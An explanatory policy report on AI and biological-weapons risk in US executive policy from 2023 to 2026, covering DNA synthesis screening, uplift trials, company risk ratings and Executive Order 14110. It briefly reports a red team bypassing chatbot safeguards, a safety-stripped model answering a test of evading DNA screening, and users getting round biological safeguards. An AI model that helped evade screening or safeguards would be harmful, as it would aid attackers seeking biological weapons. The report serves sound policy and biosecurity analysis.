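# AI-enabled biological weapons risk in US executive policy, 2023–2026

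## What is the risk, and what is DNA synthesis screening?

A biological weapon is a pathogen or toxin used deliberately to cause disease or death. Since 2023 the White House has treated the use of artificial intelligence to make such weapons as a national security risk. Under both President Biden and President Trump, its main response has been to require checks on who buys synthetic DNA and what they order. Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI led to a first set of federal screening rules in 2024. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules, and the replacement appeared on 5 November 2026.

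The formal name for the checks is nucleic acid synthesis screening. Nucleic acids are DNA and RNA, the molecules that carry genetic instructions. Synthesis means making them, chemically or with enzymes, from a written sequence of letters rather than copying them from an organism. Each letter stands for one nucleotide, and the length of an order is measured in nucleotides.

### Advice and design

AI could help an attacker in two different ways. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguished general-purpose language models from what he called biological design tools. CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, used much the same division when it explained Biden's order.

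A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT is trained on enormous amounts of text. It can explain an unfamiliar subject, pull together information from scattered papers and suggest why an experiment failed. Most of this knowledge already exists, so Sandbrink expected the main effect to be that more people could attempt what only a few trained people can do now.

A biological AI model learns mainly from biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences. Researchers use it to predict what a mutation will do, or to propose a protein that does not exist in nature. Sandbrink thought these models would matter most when used by groups that already had skill and resources. Such a group might design a pathogen worse than anything evolution has produced, which would increase the maximum possible harm. He called the risks from both kinds of AI largely speculative at the time.

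*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how researchers used two AI models, Evo and Evo 2, to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of those viruses proved viable in the laboratory. According to the paper, no published study had yet taken a new human pathogen from AI design through to laboratory testing. It also concludes that AI advice helps people much more with digital tasks than with laboratory work.

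The distinction between the two kinds of AI has also become less clear. General-purpose systems can now operate the specialized biological tools through an ordinary chat window, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science for policymakers, though there is little research on how much this helps a novice. Access to the tools is hard to restrict because many are free to download, and the review cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. The tools also have beneficial uses. According to Chan and colleagues, scientists used protein models during the Covid-19 pandemic to predict which variants would escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines.

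### Why DNA orders are a point of control

To infect anyone, an attacker has to turn a plan or genetic sequence into physical material. That takes equipment, supplies and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn in the lab and rarely write down. Sandbrink gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried to make biological weapons. Its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology and access to written procedures for turning a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax into a dangerous one, but he still failed to do it.

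Governments have long controlled access to dangerous pathogens. In the United States, a laboratory needs federal authorization to possess, use or transfer the organisms and toxins on the government's list of "select agents". Synthetic DNA offers a way around controls on existing samples, because scientists can rebuild some viruses from their genetic sequence.

Synthesis is also the step that an AI-designed sequence cannot skip. A sequence that a model has just proposed does not exist in any stored sample or animal, so anyone who wants it must either buy it or make it. If they buy it, the company has the sequence, the customer's name and the delivery address before it ships anything. This is why *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes synthesis as the key chokepoint for intercepting misuse.

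*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) records two objections to screening. An attacker could get a pathogen in other ways, and ordering short pieces of DNA is only the start of a complicated process. The first is a real limit, because screening does nothing to stop someone from stealing a natural strain from a laboratory. Screening is more useful against designed sequences, which have no natural source. The difficulty of the later laboratory work is a second barrier, but governments do not control it, and better AI assistance might lower it.

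### How a check works

Biologists routinely order custom DNA by sending a sequence to a company, which makes the material and ships it to them. A company that makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA is called a provider. The *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), describes what a provider should do before shipping an order.

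When an order arrives, the provider confirms the customer's identity. HHS recommended this for every order, whatever the sequence, and encouraged providers to check the customer's name against the government's list of people and organizations under export restrictions.

Software then compares the order with a database. HHS recommended a method called Best Match, or any method at least as good. For each stretch of 200 nucleotides, and the protein it could encode, the software finds the most similar entry in a reference collection such as GenBank, the National Institutes of Health's public DNA database. If the closest entry belongs to a pathogen or toxin that the US government regulates, the stretch is a "sequence of concern" and the software flags the order. Stretches that also occur in an unregulated organism are exempt, because dangerous and harmless microbes share some sequences and providers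 would otherwise have to review many false alarms. Because the method relies on resemblance to known sequences, it could miss AI-designed sequences that resemble nothing in the database.

A person reviews the flagged order. Under the main industry consortium's protocol, the reviewer can accept it, accept it after further questions about the customer, or reject it. This review is the expensive part of screening. Companies and other commenters told HHS in 2020 that screening was taking up a growing share of the cost of short DNA, because the DNA kept getting cheaper while expert staff did not.

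If the match is confirmed, the provider has to establish that the customer has a legitimate use for the material. Many customers do, since people who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests work with pieces of dangerous organisms. HHS listed evidence that helps, such as a university or company affiliation, the name of a biosafety officer, a research plan, grant numbers, and earlier publications. The identity check and this check for legitimate use together make up customer verification.

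A provider that is satisfied with the answers fills the order. One that still has doubts should refuse it and contact the nearest FBI field office, which has a coordinator for weapons of mass destruction. In either case, HHS recommended that the provider keep records of the order and the decision for at least three years.

Benchtop synthesizers make DNA or RNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so no provider sees the sequence. Checks on commercial suppliers cannot cover these machines, as Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan point out in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organization. The check has to happen when the machine is sold, or inside the machine. HHS recommended that manufacturers do both, by selling only to customers whose legitimacy they have verified and by building in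 software that screens each sequence before the machine makes it.

### Voluntary rules, 2002 to 2023

People worried about synthetic DNA long before they worried about AI. In 2002 three scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook, Jeronimo Cello, Aniko Paul and Eckard Wimmer, built infectious poliovirus from its published sequence and commercially available DNA. The virus paralysed or killed the mice they injected. Virologists were not greatly surprised, since others had shown two decades earlier that DNA copied from poliovirus was infectious, but the Stony Brook team had not needed a live virus to start from. Wimmer told the *New York Times* that he meant the work as a warning.

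Four years later, a reporter for the British newspaper *The Guardian* ordered a fragment of the smallpox genome and had it delivered to a house in London. *Newspaper investigation highlights bioterror fears* (Morton, 2006) reports that it cost $61.11. The fragment was harmless. It contained 78 of the genome's roughly 185,000 letters, taken from a gene for the virus's coat, with changes that made it unreadable to a cell. The company had not screened it. A check that staff ran afterwards also raised no alarm, which surprised the security specialist who had helped the newspaper make the fragment safe.

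Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called the exercise irresponsible and warned that badly designed regulation could drive buyers to make DNA themselves. On the morning the story ran, Morton found DNA synthesizers at online auctions for less than $1,000.

In December 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended mandatory screening standards. It also proposed tying federal research money to the use of suppliers that met them. Officials from several agencies considered the question the next year and preferred voluntary guidance, which they could update as the science changed and which needed no regulator.

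The industry moved first, in November 2009, when five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common protocol for screening both sequences and customers. The five held about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to the consortium's founding announcement, *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. Earlier that year, two of them, GeneArt and DNA2.0, had proposed a faster and cheaper scheme with an automatic check against a preselected list and no human review. They dropped it within months, after critics said it was weaker than what many firms already did.

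HHS issued its first guidance in October 2010, and a 2015 study by the J. Craig Venter Institute found that most companies complied, though compliance was voluntary. Synthesis technology kept advancing, and in January 2018 Canadian researchers reported building horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. Virologists had thought this infeasible, partly because the genome is so large. The White House began reviewing the guidance that year, but the review lapsed. HHS restarted it in 2020 and issued the revised guidance on 13 October 2023. The new guidance was much wider in scope, according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from HHS's preparedness office, ASPR.

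| | 2010 guidance | 2023 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Double-stranded DNA | DNA and RNA, single- or double-stranded |
| Shortest stretch to check | 200 nucleotides | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 within three years |
| Sequences of concern | Those unique to regulated pathogens and toxins | The same, plus any others known to contribute to disease or toxicity, as soon as practical |
| Who should act | Providers | Providers, resellers, makers of benchtop synthesizers, and the laboratories that buy |
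| Keeping records | Eight years | At least three years, longer where this is not a burden |
| Legal force | None | None |

The last row mattered most to the people who wrote policy in the following weeks. No federal law required providers to screen orders, though a provider could break the law by shipping certain regulated sequences to a customer without authorization. Mehta and Hopkins found that by 2024 major providers commonly screened, while smaller ones did so inconsistently.

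### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. The president can issue one without a vote in Congress, but can use only the powers that the Constitution or an existing law provides. Within those limits, the president can direct an agency to write a standard or carry out a study, and can set conditions on the money that agencies give out.

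Biden's order directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). It also directed agencies that fund research to require their grantees to buy from providers that followed the framework. The advisory board had proposed much the same approach in 2006. CSET expected the requirement to cover most biological research, because so much of that research depends on federal money, but not a lone attacker who took none. CSET thought that covering everyone would take legislation.

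A later president can also cancel an executive order. Trump revoked Biden's on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In May he issued his own, which gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the 2024 framework. More than 400 days later, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to OSTP to ask whether it had done so. The November 2026 policy rests on Trump's May 2025 order, and a future administration could revise it.

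## How strong is the evidence that AI makes biological weapons easier to produce?

Researchers use "uplift" to mean the ability that AI gives a person beyond what they could manage with other sources. Measuring uplift requires a comparison group, because a chatbot that repeats a textbook adds little for someone who could have found the textbook online. Only a few studies have one. The rest of the evidence comes from tests of the models alone, such as how well they answer virologists' questions or whether the genetic sequences they generate work in a laboratory.

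### Two trials after the 2023 order

When President Biden signed his executive order in October 2023, the worry about AI and biological weapons rested on expert judgement and demonstrations. Testers had shown that GPT-4 and its rivals would sometimes give out information relevant to a biological attack, but not that this information was better than what a search engine would find. Two studies published in January 2024 tried to find out whether it was.

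*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise at RAND, a nonprofit research organization, with chatbots from the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three people played attackers in four scenarios, including a doomsday cult and a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had a chatbot. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan of attack, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Eight specialists in biology and security then scored the plans for feasibility from 1 to 9.

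Plans made with a chatbot scored 3.30 on average, compared with 3.52 for plans made without one. If the chatbots made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about two times in three. None of the plans was detailed and accurate enough for an attacker to act on.

The internet-only group had only four teams, so the exercise could easily have missed a moderate effect. Who was on a team seemed to matter more than which tools it had. An extra team of people skilled at bypassing chatbots' safeguards got the highest score, 5.24, but the researchers attributed its biology score to careful reading of published papers rather than to the chatbot. Fewer experts scored that team's plan, and it did not go through the final discussion that lowered the other scores.

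The exercise also covered only planning. For this reason, Walsh (2024) suggested in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND overstated its result when it announced that language models do not increase the risk of an attack. Mouton and colleagues were more cautious in the report itself. They had not measured how far the models fell short, and they expected the technology to improve.

The other study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), was larger. It included 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone completed five written tasks about the stages of making and using a biological weapon. Graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing which had AI help.

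The biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than those without it, and the students 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the participants with GPT-4 were no faster. But a trial of this size could detect only very large effects. The biologists also had a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, so their result is weak evidence about the public product. The design may have hidden some of the model's value, because sessions lasted five hours at most and GPT-4 could not browse the web or analyse data. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift in access to information, and neither study involved laboratory work.

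### The evidence by July 2025

In July 2025, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, a national strategy with a short section on biosecurity. By then, officials could draw on a major scientific review, and language models had become much better at answering virology questions.

*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, published in March 2025, dealt mainly with specialized biological AI models rather than chatbots. Biden's order had called for the review, and the Department of Defense requested it from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government. The review judged that existing tools could already design toxins, though the harm from a toxin would probably stay local. The tools might predict a few of the features that make an existing pathogen more virulent, but the data were too limited for them to do it well. No tool could design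 a new virus, and the National Academies committee knew of no dataset that could train one to do so.

These were expert judgements, not trial results. The committee thought that AI helped most with ideas and design, and did not necessarily make physical production easier. It recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which officials watch for particular datasets and abilities and reassess the risk when one appears. One trigger for reassessment was a model that could predictably generate a new virus able to replicate. A committee member described the truth as "neither so dire nor so utopian" in a piece for The Connected Ideas Project, a website on biotechnology and AI.

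The virology scores came from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with a picture, and lists between four and ten statements. An answer earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1%, although they could use any source except language models and colleagues. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model of the time outscored 94% of the experts, even within their own specialities.

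This result is striking but narrow. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and it compares a model with experts. Measuring uplift would require comparing people who have the model with people who do not. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, treats the test as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

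Anthropic and OpenAI still tightened their safeguards. Both companies publish a safety report, called a system card, with each major model. In May 2025, Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reported that the company could not rule out dangerous uplift, so Anthropic released the model under AI Safety Level 3, its stricter set of protections. Part of the evidence was a trial in which novices with Claude did notably better than those without it at planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues caution that uplift studies from this period were very small, some with only eight to ten participants.

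OpenAI took a similar step in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. It classed the product as "High" in biology, the level for models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe biological threat. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* card describes this as a precaution, taken without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. In August, the *GPT-5* card put that model's reasoning version in the same class. Officials writing the Action Plan had good evidence that models knew practical virology, but very little public evidence on whether this knowledge helped anyone in a laboratory.

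### Viruses designed by AI

Six months after the National Academies reported that no tool could design a new virus, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute came close to designing one. They worked on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They posted their results in September 2025 as *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, and *Science* published the work in August 2026 as *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026).

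The team built nearly 300 designs to get the sixteen working phages, a success rate of about one in eighteen, according to CAS, a scientific information service. A mixture of the AI-designed phages cleared *E. coli* that had become resistant to the natural phage the team used as its template, which a comparable mixture of natural phages could not do.

Phages are among the simplest things with a genome, and they do not infect people. CAS notes that as genomes get longer, the number of designs a laboratory has to build and test rises much faster than the cost of computing. *From prompts to genomes*, an October 2026 paper, adds that a fluent sequence may not produce a working virus, since a virus also has to package its genome and suit its host. For human viruses, the National Academies also identified a lack of data on what makes them cause disease and spread. One success in eighteen falls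 short of the "predictable" generation in the committee's trigger, but the committee's assessment of viruses that infect bacteria was still out of date within months.

### Novices at a computer and in a laboratory

Two studies in February 2026 tested novices with AI models from the middle of 2025, and reached very different results.

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at SecureBio or the data company Scale AI, tested 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The participants worked on eight sets of biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had only the internet, while others could also consult several leading models. The study's headline figure is that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, but this is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to just over 17% with the models, a more than threefold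 increase.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without it and 22.2% for experts. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not drawing on the models' full capabilities. Safeguards made little difference, as about 90% of the participants with AI showed no sign of trouble getting past them.

The sample was small and uneven. Ten people without a science background did the question-and-answer sets, alternating between working with and without AI, and a few participants found some of the questions online. AI gave no advantage on one long virology task. The organizers had given everyone the key research paper for that task, and they suspect AI would otherwise have helped most with finding the right literature.

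In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) moved the test into a working laboratory. Their trial, the largest of its kind, was under way in Cambridge, Massachusetts, when the Action Plan came out. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

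The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. None involved a dangerous virus. The organizers told participants what to achieve but not how, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI did seem to help with one of the tasks, growing human cells. With AI, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the advantage was significant.

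Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 individual steps that the team tracked across four of the tasks.

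The result on the core tasks is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. The organizers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is better evidence against a very large effect on individual tasks, at least for novices with the models of 2025. The trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI companies founded, helped fund the trial and advised on parts of the design but had no authority over the design.

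### How the companies class their 2026 models

Anthropic now sorts its models by two levels of chemical and biological risk. A model at the lower level, CB-1, could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain a known weapon and use it. A model at CB-2 could stand in for expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 placed both at CB-1 in June. Anthropic gave the same rating to Claude Opus 5 in July and to Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September.

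Anthropic has become less sure that its models fall short of CB-2. In June it said this judgement was much less clear than it had been for earlier models, and in September it still expressed some uncertainty. In August, the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* stated that the model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user abilities unavailable elsewhere.

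These are Anthropic's judgements about its own products, and outsiders have questioned how it reaches them. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urged the company to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run more tests with human participants and commission independent assessments. The most recent automated CB-2 test that the reviewers knew of was from May.

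OpenAI published more of its numbers. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) classifies Astra as High in biology. The next level, Critical, is for a model that could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat or complete all the work without a person. For the High level, OpenAI ran four tests and based the threshold for each on human experts' scores.

| Test | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct | Expert mark |
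|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures, 108 questions | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge, 60 multiple-choice questions | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures, 156 questions | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

OpenAI relies on the adjusted scores because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. Astra passed three of the four tests on its adjusted scores and two on its raw scores. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the tests because they may now be too easy for models. It calls the High rating precautionary and acknowledges that further laboratory trials could change it.

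Astra did not reach the Critical mark on any of four further tests, most of which ask a model to predict the results of unpublished experiments. In one, Astra had to predict how mutations affect a well-studied human protein, and it scored 0.40, where 1 is a perfect prediction and OpenAI's mark was 0.60. OpenAI set the marks provisionally, with advice from outside experts, so a near miss would mean little, but Astra fell well short on three of the four tests.

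SecureBio tested Astra separately and found more signs of design ability. Astra was the first model it had tested to produce, within the limits of the task, "designable" proteins, meaning structures a real sequence could plausibly fold into. A version without the usual safety training also earned full marks for one answer on a test of evading DNA screening, although SecureBio's experts were unsure the answer would work in practice.

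Another SecureBio test measured how well a model, working alone from the published papers, could reproduce biological AI models. OpenAI reports that the version of Astra without the usual safety training reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the same six tasks. A designable protein and rebuilt software are both very far from a pathogen, but SecureBio's findings further blur Sandbrink's distinction between chatbots that advise and biological tools that design.

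### Why the results disagree

Zhang's and Hong's teams both recruited novices and gave them models of the same generation. Zhang's team found a large benefit, while Hong's found no clear benefit on its main measure. Much of the difference in results probably comes from the tasks the teams assigned.

A test question already describes the problem, and an expert has usually picked out the details that matter. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, explain it to the model, and recognize a bad answer. In the laboratory trial, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies for a DNA assembly task. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but they requested the right materials at about the same rate.

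Some of the skill is also hard to put into words. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. Poor use of the models may also have contributed, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture. But Hong and colleagues found that people who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so practice with AI may not close the gap by itself.

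Scoring also affects the results. A question-and-answer test gives credit for each correct answer, but the main measure in the laboratory trial gave credit only for finishing three difficult tasks. A participant who got much further with AI but failed at the last step counted as a failure. The benefit of AI appeared when the researchers looked at partial progress.

Planning exercises have a different weakness because experts judge a document that nobody tries to carry out. RAND also combined the biology and operations scores in a way that penalized weakness in either. One team with a chatbot scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology because its plan relied on mistaken biology. With so few teams, one bad plan could shift its group's average.

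Laboratory trials also take longer than question-based tests, so their results cover older models. A company can test a model with a set of questions before releasing it, while a trial takes months, and Hong's team published half a year after theirs ended. When the White House issued its November 2026 policy, question scores were available for current models, but the best evidence on what people could do with AI came from models more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

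### The sceptics' case

Sceptics argue that information was never the main obstacle. Aum Shinrikyo had a trained virologist and written procedures, and still failed to produce an effective biological weapon. Hong's trial partly supports the sceptics. About 94% of participants did not finish the core tasks even with a fully equipped laboratory, and AI made no visible difference to that figure.

In the same trial, however, more than half of the group without AI managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard for novices because people usually learn it from a mentor. Some hands-on skills may be easier to learn alone than experts assume. An attacker might also have more training than an undergraduate. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, the biologists gained more from GPT-4 than the students did, though the difference may be due to chance or to the biologists having a less restricted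 version of the model.

Materials are another obstacle. The trial's participants chose from a stocked inventory, while a real attacker would have to obtain everything, including the DNA. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for legislators, notes that AI-generated designs may not be viable and that someone has to make and test them to find out. Supporters of DNA screening largely agree that materials are an obstacle, and the National Academies called synthesis screening an important checkpoint. If AI does make the necessary knowledge easier to acquire, preventing an attack will depend more on how hard the materials are to obtain.

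In their RAND report, Mouton and colleagues found only 36 attacks with a biological weapon among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, and at least half of the 36 killed nobody. The record doesn't show whether such attacks are rare because few people want to carry them out, which better chatbots would not change, or because few people can. Mouton and colleagues themselves note the difficulty of developing a weapon in secret and with limited means. If that difficulty has kept the number of attacks low, the past is a poor guide to a period in which AI reduces it. An average is also of little use in judging the case that worries governments most, a single successful attack with a disease that spreads.

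Evidence about how people use AI models is still limited. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that some users had bypassed its biological safeguards, including regional access limits. According to the Congressional Research Service, the company described these users as working scientists and did not claim that they intended harm.

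## What did the 2023 executive order require on chemical and biological weapons?

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023. Its main provisions on weapons are in section 4, on safety and security. They required AI companies to report on their most powerful models and gave federal agencies tasks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Much of the order concerned other subjects, including jobs, privacy, civil rights and the government's own use of AI.

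Biological weapons got the most attention. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had told a Senate committee that AI could greatly speed up work on biological weapons within two or three years. Bill Drexel recalled this testimony in *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an annotated copy of the order from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organization. He thought it was too early to know whether Amodei was right, but saw the order as a sign that the government took the threat seriously.

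### Which models counted

The reporting duty applied to "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models that are trained on broad data, generally without people labelling it first, and are useful in many contexts. They have at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They also perform very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health.

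The order's first example of such a task was making it much easier for non-experts to design, produce, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The other examples were enabling powerful cyberattacks and escaping human control through deception.

A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses. Paul Scharre, another of the CNAS annotators, explained that the definition included models that someone could easily modify because a few hundred dollars of extra training could remove the safeguards from a model that could cost tens of millions of dollars to train.

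Scharre also called all three dangers somewhat speculative. The CBRN example is a form of uplift, and the RAND and OpenAI trials were still three months away. There was no reliable way to sort models by how much they would help an attacker, so the order sorted them by the amount of computing used to train them.

### What companies had to report

The order gave the Department of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring reports from companies developing or intending to develop dual-use foundation models. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president act to ensure that American industry can support the national defence.

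A company had to describe its training plans and how it protected training from interference. It had to state who held the finished model's weights (its parameters) and how it kept them secure. It also had to hand over the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behaviour.

The order directed NIST, the government's technical standards agency, to write guidelines for red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons, but the order did not require them to run such tests. This interim requirement did not mention chemical weapons, although the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model did.

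Commerce could decide which models were large enough to report. In the meantime, the order set two thresholds, counted in operations, the individual calculations that a computer performs during training:

| Type of model | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 operations |
| A model that learned primarily from biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations |

According to Scharre, officials said they chose the threshold of 10^26 operations to cover future systems but no existing ones. Leaked information suggested that GPT-4, the leading model at the time, was trained with about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), but one biological model was estimated to have passed the lower threshold for biological models.

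### A worked example

ESM3, a protein model released in June 2024 by a new company called EvolutionaryScale, shows the difference between the two thresholds. The company trained it to fill in hidden parts of proteins' sequence, structure and function. Its scientists used the model to design a fluorescent protein, like the one that makes some jellyfish glow, whose sequence was only 58% similar to the closest known example.

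According to EvolutionaryScale, its ESM3 model has 98 billion parameters and took more than 10^24 operations to train. That is at least ten times the biological threshold but about a hundredth of the general threshold of 10^26. If the order had set only the general threshold, the company would not have had to report the model.

Applying the lower threshold to ESM3 takes some interpretation. The model learned from protein structures and functions as well as sequences, and the order did not define "primarily" or "biological sequence data". A model that deals only with proteins also does not fit easily into a definition based on broad data and a wide range of contexts. But the interim thresholds applied to "any model" above them, so the most natural reading is that they covered ESM3. Crossing a threshold only required the developer to report and did not imply that the model was dangerous.

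The order gave no reason for making the biological threshold a thousand times lower than the general threshold of 10^26. One likely reason is that biological models were much smaller. EvolutionaryScale believed that ESM3 had used more computing than any earlier biological model, so the general threshold would have exempted all of them.

Tim Fist, who annotated this part of the order for CNAS, gave another reason. He thought narrow biological models offered a fairly clear way to cause a lot of harm in the near term, and that the lower threshold was an attempt to cover them. His example was a 2022 paper on how an AI system for discovering drugs could be misused. But that system worked with chemicals, and the order had no lower threshold for chemistry models. Developers would have had to report a chemistry model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations, far more than such a model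 is likely to need.

The order also required reports on computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second. Fist calculated that a cluster of that size, with about 50,000 of the best chips then available, could train a model at the general threshold in about 40 days. At the same rate, it could train ESM3 in roughly nine hours and a model at the biological threshold in less than an hour. Someone could therefore train a biological model that had to be reported on a much smaller cluster that did not.

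### The tasks in section 4.4

Section 4.4 of the order dealt only with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The first half required two studies of the risk, and the second half dealt with synthetic DNA. The table gives each requirement's deadline and its status when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

| Task | Who had to do it | Deadline | Position in January 2025 |
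|---|---|---|---|
| Report on AI and CBRN threats | Homeland Security | 27 April 2024 | Complete, and public since June 2024 |
| Contract for a study of AI and biosecurity | Defense Department | 27 February 2024 | Study unfinished; it appeared in March 2025 |
| Framework for synthesis screening | OSTP | 27 April 2024 | Complete, with a revision in September 2024 |
| Start of work on technical standards | NIST | 27 April 2024 | No date set for finishing |
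| Screening as a condition of research funding | Agencies that fund life-sciences research | 180 days after the framework | Not yet in force |
| Plan for stress-testing screening, then annual reports | Homeland Security | 180 days after the framework | Unclear from public sources |

### What Homeland Security concluded

The order directed the Department of Homeland Security to assess which kinds of AI model posed chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, and to recommend how the government should regulate or oversee their training, release and use. The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office wrote the resulting report, which concentrated on chemical and biological agents.

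Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quotes the main warning, that wide access to advanced AI could improve attackers' ability "to conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks". Publicly available tools could help malicious people learn to make and deliver chemical and biological weapons. Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) adds that the Department of Homeland Security still regarded access to a laboratory as an obstacle. The department worried that cloud laboratories, which run experiments under customers' remote control, could let someone develop parts of a weapon unnoticed.

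The department also said that weaknesses in American chemical and biological security regulation, combined with more use of AI, could make dangerous research outcomes more likely, whether intentional or not. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* reports that there was also no overall legal framework for overseeing AI research. The department suggested that existing laws, such as those on exports and foreign investment, could fill some of the gap.

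Several recommendations applied to chemistry and biology alike:

- Agencies should develop criteria for keeping some sensitive data, such as genetic sequences linked to disease or toxicity, out of public databases that AI developers could use for training.
- The government should write test questions for language models, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses".
- Developers should have outsiders test models before release, and should report hazards that emerge afterwards.
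- Suppliers of high-risk tools and services should check who their customers are, and remote laboratories should face more oversight.

The recommendation on data was specific enough to act on. The National Academies later found that a shortage of data was limiting biological models, which is a reason to take the recommendation seriously. Much of the rest was less concrete. FedScoop reported that many of the proposals were about building agreement among agencies and experts, and that it was unclear how the test questions for language models would work.

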